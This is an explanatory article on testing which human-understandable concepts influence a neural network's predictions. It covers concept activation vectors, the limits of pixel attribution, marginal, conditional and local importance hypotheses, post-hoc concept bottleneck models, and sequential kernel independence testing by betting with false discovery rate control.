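# Testing Which Human-Understandable Concepts Influence a Neural Network's Predictions

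## What is a concept direction, and why test concepts rather than pixels?

Concept-based explanation is a branch of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. It describes a network's predictions in terms of properties that people have words for, such as "striped" or "wrinkled", whereas older methods use raw inputs such as pixels. A network turns every input into a list of numbers, called a vector, before it makes a prediction, and a direction in the space of those vectors can often represent a property. An analyst can use that direction to measure how much of the property each input contains, then test statistically whether the predictions depend on that property.

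In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) gave these directions their usual name, concept activation vectors (CAVs), and showed how to learn one from a few dozen example images. Most later work is also on image classifiers, though researchers have applied the idea to medical images, DNA sequences and language models.

### Encoder, embedding and classifier head

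A classifier can be split into two parts. The encoder f maps an input x to an embedding h = f(x), a vector of fixed length. The classifier head g maps the embedding to a prediction ŷ = g(h), such as a score for the class "zebra". The head does not receive x, so x can affect the prediction only through h. Embeddings often have several hundred entries, and a single entry usually means nothing to a person. Kim and colleagues describe this difficulty as one of translating between two vector spaces, one built from pixels and activations and the other from human concepts.

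We can relate an embedding to a direction by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. For example, the dot product of the embedding h = (1, 2, 2) and the direction (2, 1, 2) is 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8. For another embedding, (−2, 2, 1), the same direction gives −4 + 2 + 2 = 0. The dot product is positive when two vectors point broadly the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point broadly opposite ways. The simplest classifier head is a dot product between the embedding and a vector of learned weights.

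### What pixel attribution reports

Before concept-based explanations, the standard way to explain an image classifier was to score its pixels. The image-specific saliency map goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). To make one, an analyst computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel and draws the pixels with large derivatives as bright spots. Small changes to these bright pixels would change the score most. Such maps tend to be noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes.

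*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) moved the calculation to a late layer of the network, where the image is represented as a stack of coarse grids called channels. Each channel records how strongly one learned filter responds at each location. Grad-CAM takes the derivative of the class score with respect to every grid cell and averages the derivatives within each channel to get that channel's weight. It then sums the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero. For the networks in the original paper, the result is a 14 by 14 heatmap, which software stretches over the image.

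Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them the basis of SHAP, a widely used attribution method. In SHAP, the players are input features, which for an image can be patches of neighbouring pixels. Suppose a bird classifier outputs 0.1 with both the head and the wing masked, 0.5 with only the head visible, 0.2 with only the wing visible and 0.9 with both visible. Adding the head first raises the output by 0.4, and adding it after the wing raises it by 0.7, so the head's Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The wing's is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.8, the difference between the output with both parts visible and the output with both masked. With more features, the average is taken over every possible order of adding them, and the number of orders grows so fast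 that SHAP has to approximate the average.

All three methods assign importance to places in the input, but they do not identify which property of a place mattered. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) gives the example of a radiologist who has a model's malignancy estimate for a lung nodule and wants to know whether the nodule's size or its spiculation (the spikes along its edge) influenced the estimate. Both properties occupy the same pixels, so a model that responds to size and a model that responds to spikes could both produce a map with a bright spot on the nodule. The radiologist could use that map to rule out other regions, such as the ribs, but not to tell which of the two properties mattered.

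The same gap appears with ordinary photographs. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, computed a map for a picture that a network had classified as a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The map marked the bird's black eye and red stripe, but did not show whether their colour, their shape or both had led to the classification. In another example, a network estimated the ages of three people, and the map highlighted the eyes for all three. Their own method, which traces relevance through individual channels, linked one estimate to large irises and another to heavy wrinkles. Selvaraju and colleagues had already acknowledged that a Grad-CAM heatmap locates the cat but does not make clear why the network chose "tiger cat". Overlaying a finer pixel map brought out stripes and pointed ears,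 but a person still had to recognise them. People can do that with photographs, but nobody can recognise a regulatory pattern in DNA by looking at highlighted letters. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) gives this as a reason to narrow down which parts of a genomic network to analyse.

Kim and colleagues also object that a saliency map covers only one picture, so anyone making a claim about a whole class has to look through many maps and form an impression. If the ears are brighter in one cat's map than in another's, it is unclear how important ears are for "cat" in general. Nor can the user choose which concept to ask about. They also cite evidence that networks with randomised weights can produce maps similar to those of the trained network, which casts doubt on whether some maps show even where in the picture the important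 pixels are.

Pixel maps have the advantage of not requiring a list of concepts in advance, so they can highlight a region that nobody thought to ask about. Achtibat and colleagues raise this as a criticism of tests of predefined concepts, which need labelled examples and can only confirm or reject what the analyst proposes. User studies are needed to determine whether people in practice understand a model better from concepts than from maps.

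### Three ways to obtain a concept direction

The assumption that a direction can represent a concept such as "stripes" is called the linear representation hypothesis. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) support it with evidence that simple linear classifiers can recover many concepts from embeddings, and that adding a direction to a network's activations can shift its behaviour in the expected way. There are also well-documented counterexamples, such as features that spread over several interacting subspaces. Barez, Wu and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems the right level of confidence here.

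The original method for finding a concept direction uses a linear classifier. An analyst collects images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images, then runs both through the encoder. The analyst then trains a classifier to separate the two groups of embeddings with a flat boundary, the set of points where v·h + b = 0. The vector v is perpendicular to this boundary, points toward the striped examples, and serves as the concept direction. Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 concept images from a search engine, and the concept need not be among the network's classes or training labels. According to *Probing the Probes* (2025), the classifier is commonly a linear support vector machine or a logistic regression. A different set of random images gives a somewhat different v.

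A simpler construction skips the classifier. Average the embeddings of the concept examples, average those of the other examples, and subtract:

c = mean(embeddings with the concept) − mean(embeddings without it)

If striped images average (3, 1, 2) and the others average (1, 0, 0), subtracting gives the direction (2, 1, 2) from the example above. *ConEx* (2026) builds its concept directions this way and cites earlier work that found such directions more robust to perturbations than classifier-based ones. The method also works on text. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) includes it among the ways to extract a direction from a language model's hidden states. The two methods can give different directions because a classifier is trained to separate the groups as well as possible. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) argues that this makes classifiers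 pick up signals unrelated to the concept. An analyst has to check how well any direction captures its concept.

The third construction needs a phrase instead of example images. It relies on vision-language models such as CLIP, which OpenAI researchers introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that map into the same embedding space. It was trained on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs to give each image a high cosine similarity with its own text and a low one with the other texts in the batch. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one.) The text encoder turns "stripes" into a vector that an analyst can compare directly with image embeddings. This takes far less work than collecting photographs, but the network being tested must embed images in the same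 space as the text, which an arbitrary classifier does not do. Words can also be ambiguous. In two examples from the CLIP paper, "boxer" may mean a dog or an athlete, and "crane" appears in the ImageNet dataset as both a bird and a machine. Putting the label into a short sentence, "A photo of a" followed by the label, raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points.

However the analyst obtains the direction c, the concept score of an input is

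z = c·h

With both vectors scaled to length one, z lies between −1 and 1. The direction (2, 1, 2) has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and so does the embedding (1, 2, 2). Their dot product was 8, so z = 8/9, or about 0.89, which indicates that the image contains a lot of stripes. The embedding (−2, 2, 1) scores 0. An analyst interested in twenty concepts computes twenty such scores per image. The tests use these scores and the prediction ŷ as data.

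### The vocabulary of testing

The procedure needs a safeguard against chance. Even a random set of images yields a CAV, as Kim and colleagues point out, and in a finite sample that CAV's scores will nearly always show some association with the predictions.

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement that the effect being tested for is absent. Here, the null hypothesis might be that the zebra score is statistically independent of the stripes score, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. One way to compute it is to compare the real correlation between the scores with correlations from shuffled data. We record both scores for 1,000 images that were not used to train the network (auditing data) and measure their correlation.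 We then repeatedly shuffle the stripes scores among the images at random, which breaks any link between the two scores, and measure the correlation each time. If 19 of 999 shuffles give a correlation at least as strong as the real one, the p-value is (19 + 1)/1,000 = 0.02.

The analyst chooses a significance level α beforehand, often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when p ≤ α. The false positive rate is the probability of calling a concept important when the null hypothesis is true, and a valid test keeps it at or below α. Because this guarantee applies to the procedure rather than to any single result, a p-value of 0.02 does not mean there is a 2% chance that stripes are unimportant. Nor would a p-value of 0.4 show that stripes are unimportant, since the sample may have been too small to detect their influence.

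Testing many concepts at once makes false positives more likely. Testing twenty unimportant concepts at α = 0.05 produces one false positive on average, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Analysts therefore often control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of wrong findings among all concepts called important. If an audit identifies ten concepts as important and two of them are not, the share of wrong findings in that audit is 20%. Controlling the FDR at 10% keeps the average share over many audits at or below 10%, though any single audit may exceed it.

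Concepts are also more practical to test than pixels. Teneggi and Sulam work with about 20 concepts, while an image can have 100,000 pixels or more. Some of their tests need a model of how each feature varies given all the others, which is manageable for 20 concept scores but takes a lot of computation for a whole image.

### Readable, related or used

"The network relies on stripes" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

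- Can a concept be read from the embedding? A classifier that predicts the concept from h with high accuracy on new images shows that it can.
- Do predictions vary with the concept? This concerns statistical dependence between ŷ and z over some set of inputs, and it is what an independence test examines.
- Does the network use the concept? The answer depends on what happens to the prediction when somebody changes the concept inside the network and leaves everything else as it was.

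A network with a three-number embedding shows how these questions differ. Suppose the head outputs the first entry of the embedding, ŷ = h₁, and the third entry records how much grass is in the picture, so that the concept direction for grass is (0, 0, 1) and z = h₃. Grass can then be read exactly from the embedding. If zebra photographs usually contain grass, h₁ and h₃ rise together across the images, so the prediction also varies with grass. But changing h₃ alone leaves ŷ unchanged, so the network does not use grass. If a test reports dependence between the zebra score and grass, its result is a correct answer to the second question, but it would be a mistake to treat it as an answer to the third.

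Trained networks show similar mismatches. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in an image. This kind of network keeps a vector for each patch of the image, plus a summary vector that feeds the final prediction. In the last layers, a linear classifier could read the total count from the vector of a single object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that vector with its counterpart from an image with a different count did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, the classifier recovered the count poorly from the object patches, yet swapping one patch's vector could change the prediction from 1 to 2. The network was small, the images were artificial, and the swaps covered only 20 pairs of images, so the result does not indicate how common such mismatches are. But it does show that we can't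 tell whether a network uses a concept from how well a classifier can read it.

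## What does it mean for a prediction to depend on a concept?

Teneggi and Sulam define three null hypotheses for testing whether a concept such as stripes matters to a prediction. Two concern a whole population of inputs and one a single input. A concept can be important under one definition and unimportant under another, so a finding that stripes are important means little unless we know which null hypothesis was tested.

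Below, capital letters stand for quantities that vary from input to input. A randomly drawn input has the embedding H, the prediction Ŷ = g(H) for one chosen class, and the score Zⱼ = cⱼ·H for concept j. Z₋ⱼ stands for the scores of all the other concepts on the analyst's list. The symbol ⫫ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "given".

### Global marginal importance

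The simplest null hypothesis leaves the other concepts out:

H₀: Ŷ ⫫ Zⱼ

Stripes have global marginal importance if a model's zebra scores depend statistically on how striped the images are. If the scores are independent of stripes, very striped images and plain ones have the same distribution of scores.

With a linear head, ŷ = w·h, we need data to tell whether the prediction is statistically independent of a concept. If the weight vector w is orthogonal (at right angles) to the concept direction c, then w·c = 0, and adding any amount of c to an embedding leaves the prediction unchanged. But Lemma 1 in Teneggi and Sulam's paper shows that, with embeddings of three or more dimensions, neither orthogonality nor independence implies the other.

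A prediction can depend on a concept score even when their directions are orthogonal. Suppose embeddings are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius one, the prediction is the first coordinate, and the concept score is the second, so that w = (1, 0, 0), c = (0, 1, 0) and w·c = 0. The squares of an embedding's coordinates must add up to 1. If the concept score is 0.9, its square is 0.81, so the square of the prediction can be at most 0.19. The prediction therefore lies between −0.44 and 0.44. If the concept score is 0, the prediction can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and it falls outside ±0.44 about 71% of the time. The concept score thus gives information about the size of the prediction but not its sign. Their correlation is zero, so a shuffling test based on correlation would miss the dependence.

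This example shows that the problem can occur, but it is not a common danger. On a sphere in 512 dimensions, concept scores above 0.13 are rare, and even a score of 0.13 only lowers the largest possible prediction from 1 to 0.99.

Correlated coordinates matter more in practice, as in the earlier example of a head that ignores grass. Suppose the prediction is h₁ and the grass score is h₂, and both follow normal distributions with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The average prediction is then 1.2 for images with a grass score of 2 and −1.2 for images with a grass score of −2. But the weights and the concept direction are again orthogonal, so moving the embedding slightly along the concept direction doesn't change the prediction. Kim and colleagues measure a concept's influence with the TCAV score (short for "testing with concept activation vectors"), which is the share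 of a class's inputs whose prediction rises after such a move. For grass, this score would be 0%.

The reverse is also possible with the same embeddings. If the head is ŷ = h₁ − 0.6h₂, the covariance of the prediction with h₂ is 0.6 − 0.6×1 = 0, and for jointly normal variables zero covariance means independence. Grass now has no marginal importance, although moving an embedding one unit along the grass direction lowers the prediction by 0.6. This happens because the head subtracts the part of h₁ that can be predicted from grass. Teneggi and Sulam get the same effect with vectors of length one. They pair embeddings that have opposite concept scores but identical predictions, then pick one of each pair by a coin toss. Their construction needs at least three dimensions because the lengths are fixed. Without fixed lengths, two dimensions are enough, as the normal example shows.

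One formula covers these cases. For a linear head, the covariance between prediction and concept score is

Cov(Ŷ, Z) = wᵀΣc

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, which records how their entries vary together. The dot product w·c leaves out Σ. It describes the head alone, while statistical dependence describes the head together with a population of images. An audit on safari photographs could therefore find grass important for "zebra" while an audit of the same network on zoo photographs does not, and both could be right.

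The formula also shows that this null hypothesis is rarely exactly true, because a randomly chosen direction almost never makes wᵀΣc exactly zero. Even a direction that stands for nothing will usually have some marginal importance, though it may be tiny. If an embedding has 512 uncorrelated entries with equal variance, the score for a random direction typically has a correlation of about 0.04 with the prediction. At α = 0.05, an analyst would need about 4,000 images for an 80% chance of detecting that correlation. Rejecting the null hypothesis with a large enough sample is therefore weak evidence that a concept matters much.

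### Global conditional importance

Teneggi and Sulam give the example of a "dog" classifier and the concept "stick". Dogs often appear in photographs with sticks, so the dog score may well vary with the stick score. But among images with the same scores for "tail" and "paws", the stick score may tell us nothing more. The null hypothesis for this comparison is

H₀: Ŷ ⫫ Zⱼ | Z₋ⱼ

Concept j has global conditional importance if the prediction varies with its score among images with the same scores for all other concepts. Its score then contains information about the prediction that the other scores lack.

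The definition comes from *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016), which addresses the problem of finding the genetic variants that matter for a disease among a very large number of candidates. Neighbouring variants tend to occur together, so a marginal test flags many that have no influence on the disease but sit close to one that does. The paper calls a variable "null" if the outcome is independent of it given all the others.

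A simulation in *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* shows how large the difference can be. Some units of a small network detected DNA patterns that had no effect on a simulated outcome but had a correlation of 0.5 with patterns that did. Given enough data, marginal tests flagged at least one of these units in nearly every run, while conditional tests did so in about 5% of runs, the intended rate. The units did carry information about the outcome, so the marginal tests were working correctly, but other units already supplied that information.

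Conditioning only accounts for the concepts the analyst lists. In the normal example with ŷ = h₁, let h₁ be the score for "stripes". Once we know the stripes score, we know the prediction, so grass has no conditional importance. If the analyst leaves out stripes and tests grass alongside an unrelated concept such as "indoors", grass becomes conditionally important. A claim of conditional importance is therefore incomplete without the list of other concepts.

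A concept can be conditionally important without being marginally important. Candès and colleagues give an example with two fair coin tosses and an outcome that equals 1 when exactly one coin lands heads. Either toss alone gives no information about the outcome, but given one toss, the other determines it, so both tosses are conditionally important even though neither is marginally important. The head ŷ = h₁ − 0.6h₂ behaves the same way. Grass has no marginal importance there, but among images with equal stripes scores, the prediction falls as the grass score rises. An analyst who runs only marginal tests, or uses them to decide which concepts to test conditionally, would miss such cases. In their image experiments, Teneggi and Sulam rejected the conditional null hypothesis less often than the marginal one, and they attribute this to conditional independence being the stronger condition,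 but these examples show that the conditional null is not always harder to reject.

### Why near-synonyms can both drop out

Conditional tests have a weakness of their own when the list contains two names for nearly the same thing. Let "stripes" and "striped pattern" have scores with a correlation ρ = 0.98, and let each have a correlation r = 0.6 with the zebra score. Both are marginally important, and about 20 images are enough for an 80% chance of detecting either one. The correlation that remains between the zebra score and one of them, after accounting linearly for the other, is the partial correlation:

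(r − rρ) / √((1 − r²)(1 − ρ²)) = 0.012 / 0.159 ≈ 0.075

Detecting a correlation this small takes about 1,400 images. In an audit with 400 images, both concepts would probably appear unimportant, and a reader might conclude that the network doesn't use stripes.

In this example both null hypotheses are false, but the audit lacks the data to reject them. If the two scores were identical, both null hypotheses would be true, since each score would add nothing to the other. Candès and colleagues discuss a similar case with three variables, where X₃ = X₁ − X₂ and the outcome depends on X₁ + X₂. Any two of the variables determine the third, so all three count as null even though together they carry all the available information. If even slight noise is added to X₃, X₁ and X₂ are no longer null. Candès and colleagues regard such cases as a subtlety that should not distract from the main problem.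 That seems reasonable for genetic measurements, but less so for lists of words, where it is easy to include near-duplicates by accident.

Looking for the smallest set of concepts that explains the predictions does not avoid the problem. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) points out that this set may not be unique if two features are identical, because the set could include either one.

A better remedy is to test similar concepts as a group, with the null hypothesis that the prediction is independent of the whole group given everything outside it. In one case in the DNA simulations, pairs of patterns had a correlation of 0.9. Conditional tests of single units became reliable only with 2,000 or 4,000 sequences, depending on how the units were scored. Tests that began with large clusters of units and worked down to smaller ones located the signal in almost every pair with as few as 200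 sequences. These tests used the simulated outcome, not the network's prediction, but the same arithmetic applies to both. An analyst can also remove one of the two similar concepts before testing. Either way, the analyst has to decide before seeing the results, or the false positive rate no longer holds.

### Local conditional importance

A radiologist usually wants to know about the scan on the screen, not about scans in general. For a single input, Teneggi and Sulam compare two distributions of the prediction. Let S be a set of concepts that does not include concept j. Ŷ(S) is the prediction for a random embedding whose scores for the concepts in S equal those of the input. Ŷ(S ∪ {j}) is the prediction when the score for concept j has to match as well. The null hypothesis is that the two have the same distribution:

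H₀: Ŷ(S ∪ {j}) =ᵈ Ŷ(S)

The predictions still vary after the scores are fixed because twenty scores cannot determine an embedding with several hundred entries. Many embeddings share the same scores, and the head can give each a different prediction.

Suppose we have a photograph of an English springer spaniel standing in water, and S contains only "water". We gather embeddings with the same water score as the photograph and pass them through the head. To use invented numbers, 30% of them might get a springer score above 0.5, rising to 50% when we keep only embeddings that also match the photograph's score for "fishing". The two distributions of springer scores differ, so "fishing" is locally important for this photograph. Teneggi and Sulam report a similar result, in which "fishing" was important for an image of a dog in water, though it may not be important for the springer class as a whole.

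A concept can also matter when its score is low. If a photograph contains no stripes, holding that fact fixed may lower its zebra score, which would make the absence of stripes locally important.

The result depends on S, and with 14 concepts, each concept has 2¹³ = 8,192 possible sets S. Testing them all is impractical, so Teneggi and Sulam average over random sets of a fixed size. Larger sets generally leave less for one additional concept to contribute, so importance measured given one other concept is not interchangeable with importance measured given four.

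Local importance does not describe what would happen if someone changed a concept in a particular image, though the word "local" may suggest that it does. The head ŷ = h₁ does not use grass. Yet when S is empty and a photograph has a grass score of 2, fixing that score moves the average prediction from 0 to 1.2, so grass is locally important. For a photograph with a grass score of 0, fixing the score lowers the standard deviation of the prediction from 1 to 0.8, so the null hypothesis is false again. Both results reflect which images tend to contain grass. When S includes stripes, fixing the grass score no longer changes the distribution of predictions.

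### Post-hoc concept bottleneck models

A rival approach builds a new model whose dependence on concepts is easy to see. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced networks with a layer in which each entry corresponds to one human-specified concept, so that the final prediction has to go through the concepts. Training such a network requires images with concept labels, which most datasets lack. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed that requirement by starting from a network that somebody has already trained. They keep its encoder, obtain concept directions from example images or from CLIP's text encoder, and compute the concept scores z for every training image. They then fit a new linear model,

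prediction = β·z + b

to the true labels, with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero. The weights β serve as the explanation. In a model for skin lesions with eight concepts, for instance, "blue-whitish veil" and "irregular streaks" counted towards a malignant diagnosis, which agrees with medical knowledge.

But whose behaviour do those weights explain? The original head g plays no part in the fitting. If we replaced g with a head that gives every lesion the same score, the weights would stay exactly as they were. They show that blue-whitish veils can be read from the embedding and help to predict the diagnosis. They do not show that the original network's predictions vary with veils. In Teneggi and Sulam's terms, a weight of zero corresponds to the null hypothesis

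H₀: Y ⫫ Zⱼ | Z₋ⱼ

with the true label Y where their own null hypothesis has the prediction Ŷ. The difference matters most when the network has learned something it should not have. Imagine a lesion classifier that raises its malignancy score whenever a ruler is in the picture. If rulers tell us nothing about the diagnosis once we know the medical concepts, the bottleneck model can give "ruler" a weight of zero while the original network's predictions depend on it heavily.

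Inferring independence from a weight also requires assumptions. Candès and colleagues prove that a zero coefficient is equivalent to conditional independence in generalized linear models (a family that includes linear and logistic regression), provided that no variable is perfectly predictable from the others. The equivalence fails if, for example, X₂ only records whether X₁ is positive, because X₂ can then have a coefficient of 1 but add no information beyond X₁. The model must also have the right form. A linear model would give both coins in the earlier example a weight of about zero, although together they determine the outcome. Tests on the original predictions don't assume such a form, but the conditional tests need a way to sample concept scores or embeddings given other scores, which requires its own assumptions.

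A good fit to the labels also doesn't show that the concepts mean what their names suggest. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept directions with random ones. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the resulting models were about as accurate as models with the same number of real concepts. Each score is one linear equation about the embedding, so with enough scores the new classifier can in effect recover the embedding, regardless of what the concepts are called. Testing the original predictions doesn't rule out meaningless directions either, because a random direction will usually have some marginal importance.

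If people use the bottleneck model in place of the original network, its weights describe the deployed model exactly, and a user who finds an unwanted concept among them can delete it. However, the bottleneck model is often less accurate than the original. To recover the lost accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues propose a hybrid that adds a second predictor, r(h), which works directly on the embedding. But r(h) can depend on rulers, or on anything else in the embedding, and the concept weights won't show it.

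## How can betting against independence limit false findings?

In the shuffling test described earlier, the analyst must fix the number of images before seeing any results. This is hard because nobody knows in advance how strongly the zebra score depends on stripes. If 1,000 images give a p-value of 0.06, adding another 500 and testing again raises the chance of a false positive, as does every further test. An analyst who tests at α = 0.05 after each fifth of the data, and stops at the first significant result, has a false positive rate of about 14%.

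Testing by betting lets the analyst check the results after every observation. Shafer (2020), in *Testing by betting*, proposed measuring the evidence against a hypothesis by how many times over a person could multiply their money by betting against it at fair odds. In his view, multiplying the money by 5 might merit attention, and multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. Teneggi and Sulam use such bets to test whether predictions depend on concepts.

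### The wealth rule

An imaginary bettor starts with one unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis in rounds. Her wealth after round t is

K₀ = 1, Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁(1 + vₜκₜ)

The stake vₜ is the fraction of her wealth that she bets, and the payoff κₜ is a number between −1 and 1 that depends on the new data. With a stake of 0.2, a payoff of 1 raises her wealth by 20% and a payoff of −0.5 lowers it by 10%. She must choose the stake and the payoff formula before she sees that round's data.

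We reject the null hypothesis once her wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. At a steady gain of 20% per round, this takes 17 rounds, since 1.2¹⁶ ≈ 18.5 and 1.2¹⁷ ≈ 22.2. The steady gain is a simplification, since real wealth goes up and down. Wealth can at most double in a round, so any test of this kind needs at least five rounds to reject at this α.

### Why false positives stay below α

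The argument needs the game to be fair, which means that if the null hypothesis is true, the expected payoff is zero whatever has happened so far:

E[κₜ | past] = 0

The stake depends only on the past, so it cannot change this. The expected wealth after the next round is therefore

E[Kₜ | past] = Kₜ₋₁(1 + vₜ × 0) = Kₜ₋₁

A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value, and a supermartingale is one whose expected next value is at most its current value. The bettor's wealth is both, and it never becomes negative because she cannot lose more than she has.

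Ville's inequality, from 1939, says that a non-negative supermartingale starting at 1 has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting* (Ramdas, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose the bettor quits when her wealth reaches 20, or after N rounds if it never does. Quitting is the same as staking nothing from then on, so her expected final wealth is still at most 1. Let p be the probability that she reaches 20. Her wealth is never negative, so her expected final wealth is also at least 20p. Therefore 20p ≤ 1, and p is at most 0.05. This bound holds for every N, so it also holds with no limit on the number of rounds.

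The 5% limit on the chance of a false rejection therefore holds no matter when the analyst stops. If the images run out when her wealth is 12, she can collect more next month and continue from 12. If her wealth reaches 21 and later falls to 15, the rejection stands. If she decides to stop early based on the results so far, her wealth at that point is an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis.

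She needs new images in every round, because reusing the same 400 images would let her bet on results she already knows. The earlier cautions about interpreting p-values also apply to wealth.

### A fair bet from two images

To test global marginal importance, we need a payoff that is fair whenever the prediction and the concept score are independent. Podkopaev, Blöbaum and colleagues (2022) showed how to build one in *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing*, which introduced a test called SKIT. Each round of the test uses two new images. Suppose the first has high zebra and stripes scores, and the second has low scores for both. Swapping the stripes scores gives two artificial pairs, high zebra with low stripes and low zebra with high stripes. If the scores are independent, the real and swapped pairings were equally likely to occur.

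The bettor has a function ρ(ŷ, z), learned from earlier rounds, that is large for combinations she expects to see more often than independence would predict. She adds up ρ for the two real pairs and subtracts ρ for the two swapped pairs:

D = ρ(ŷ₁, z₁) + ρ(ŷ₂, z₂) − ρ(ŷ₁, z₂) − ρ(ŷ₂, z₁)

The payoff is κ = tanh(D), which maps any number D to a value between −1 and 1. Because tanh(−D) = −tanh(D), if one pairing gives a payoff of 0.3, the other gives −0.3. Under independence both pairings are equally likely, so the expected payoff is zero.

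This works for any ρ fixed before the round, so a badly learned ρ costs the bettor money but cannot raise the false positive rate. If she could choose ρ after seeing the two images, she could pick the sign that wins.

The images should also come in random order. If both scores drift together over time, as they might when the auditing data are video frames from morning to night, the two pairings are no longer equally likely. Podkopaev and colleagues give an example in which the game stops being fair. Their test allows drift in only one of the two scores at a time. A stored collection of photographs can simply be shuffled before the test.

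### Learning what to bet on with kernels

The function ρ comes from a kernel, which is a formula for the similarity of two values. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. With one kernel for predictions and one for concept scores, and averages taken over all earlier images i,

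ρ(ŷ, z) = mean[k(ŷᵢ, ŷ) k(zᵢ, z)] − mean[k(ŷᵢ, ŷ)] × mean[k(zᵢ, z)]

The first term measures how often similar combinations have occurred, and the second how often they would occur if the scores were independent.

For example, suppose every score is either high or low, and similarity is 1 between equal values and 0 between different ones. Suppose also that two of four earlier images were high on both zebra and stripes, and two were low on both. Then ρ = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for high-high and for low-low, and ρ = 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 for the two mixed combinations. If one of the next two images is high-high and the other is low-low, D = 1 and the payoff is tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, so a stake of 0.2 raises the wealth by about 15%. If both are high-high, swapping changes nothing and the payoff is zero.

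This choice of ρ is connected to the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions. The MMD is the largest difference between a function's average under one distribution and its average under the other, where the kernel determines which functions are allowed. Here the two distributions are those of the real pairs and of pairs drawn as if the scores were independent. Up to scaling, ρ estimates the function that achieves the largest difference.

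The kernel determines what kinds of dependence the bettor can exploit. With a linear kernel, k(a, b) = ab, the difference D is the covariance of past scores times (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)(z₁ − z₂), so she can profit only from correlation. Podkopaev and colleagues simulated points spread over a sphere, the earlier example of dependence without correlation, and the linear test rejected independence no more often than α. RBF kernels are "characteristic", meaning the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so they can in principle detect any dependence.

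Each round compares the new scores with all earlier ones, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of rounds. A conventional kernel test also takes quadratic time, but it must repeat the calculation on hundreds of shuffled datasets to find its threshold. The betting test doesn't need these repetitions because its threshold is fixed at 1/α from the start.

### How much to stake

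Any stake based on past data keeps the test valid, but a poor one can make it useless. Podkopaev and colleagues give the example of a bet that pays 1 with probability 3/5 and −1 with probability 2/5. The average payoff is 0.2, so the bettor's expected wealth grows fastest if she stakes everything. But she would then lose everything at the first loss. Since wealth multiplies from round to round, its long-run growth depends on the expected logarithm of the factor 1 + vκ. A stake of 1/5 makes this as large as possible:

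0.6 ln(1.2) + 0.4 ln(0.8) ≈ 0.020

At this rate the wealth reaches 20 after about 150 rounds. Doubling the stake to 2/5 gives an expected logarithm of −0.002, so the wealth eventually goes to zero even though every bet favours the bettor.

In a real test she doesn't know the probabilities, so she has to learn the stake as she goes. Teneggi and Sulam use a method called the online Newton step. It starts with v = 0 and a = 1, and after each round computes

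z = κ / (1 + vκ), a ← a + z², v ← v + 2.22 z / a

Here z measures how much a slightly larger stake would have helped in the round just played, and is not a concept score. If the new stake falls outside the allowed range, the method moves it to the nearest limit. The range is 0 to 1 for Teneggi and Sulam and 0 to 1/2 for Podkopaev and colleagues. If the first payoff is 0.2, the stake rises from 0 to 0.43. If the next is −0.2, it drops back to 0. These jumps shrink as the running total a grows, and the stake settles down.

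Podkopaev and colleagues prove a guarantee for this method in the version of SKIT that uses a scaled ρ without tanh. If the scores are dependent and the kernel is characteristic, the wealth grows exponentially and the test eventually rejects with probability 1.

### Twenty concepts at once

An audit of 20 concepts has one wealth process per concept. If we called a concept important whenever its wealth reached 20, we would be back to one expected false positive when none of the 20 matters. Teneggi and Sulam therefore control the false discovery rate with a greedy procedure. With m concepts, they find the one whose wealth reaches m/α first and call it important. Among the rest, they find the one whose wealth reached m/(2α) first, then m/(3α), and so on, until no remaining concept has reached the required level.

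| Position | Wealth required (m = 20, α = 0.05) | Rounds at a steady 20% gain |
|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 33 |
| Second | 200 | 30 |
| Third | 133 | 27 |
| Twentieth | 20 | 17 |

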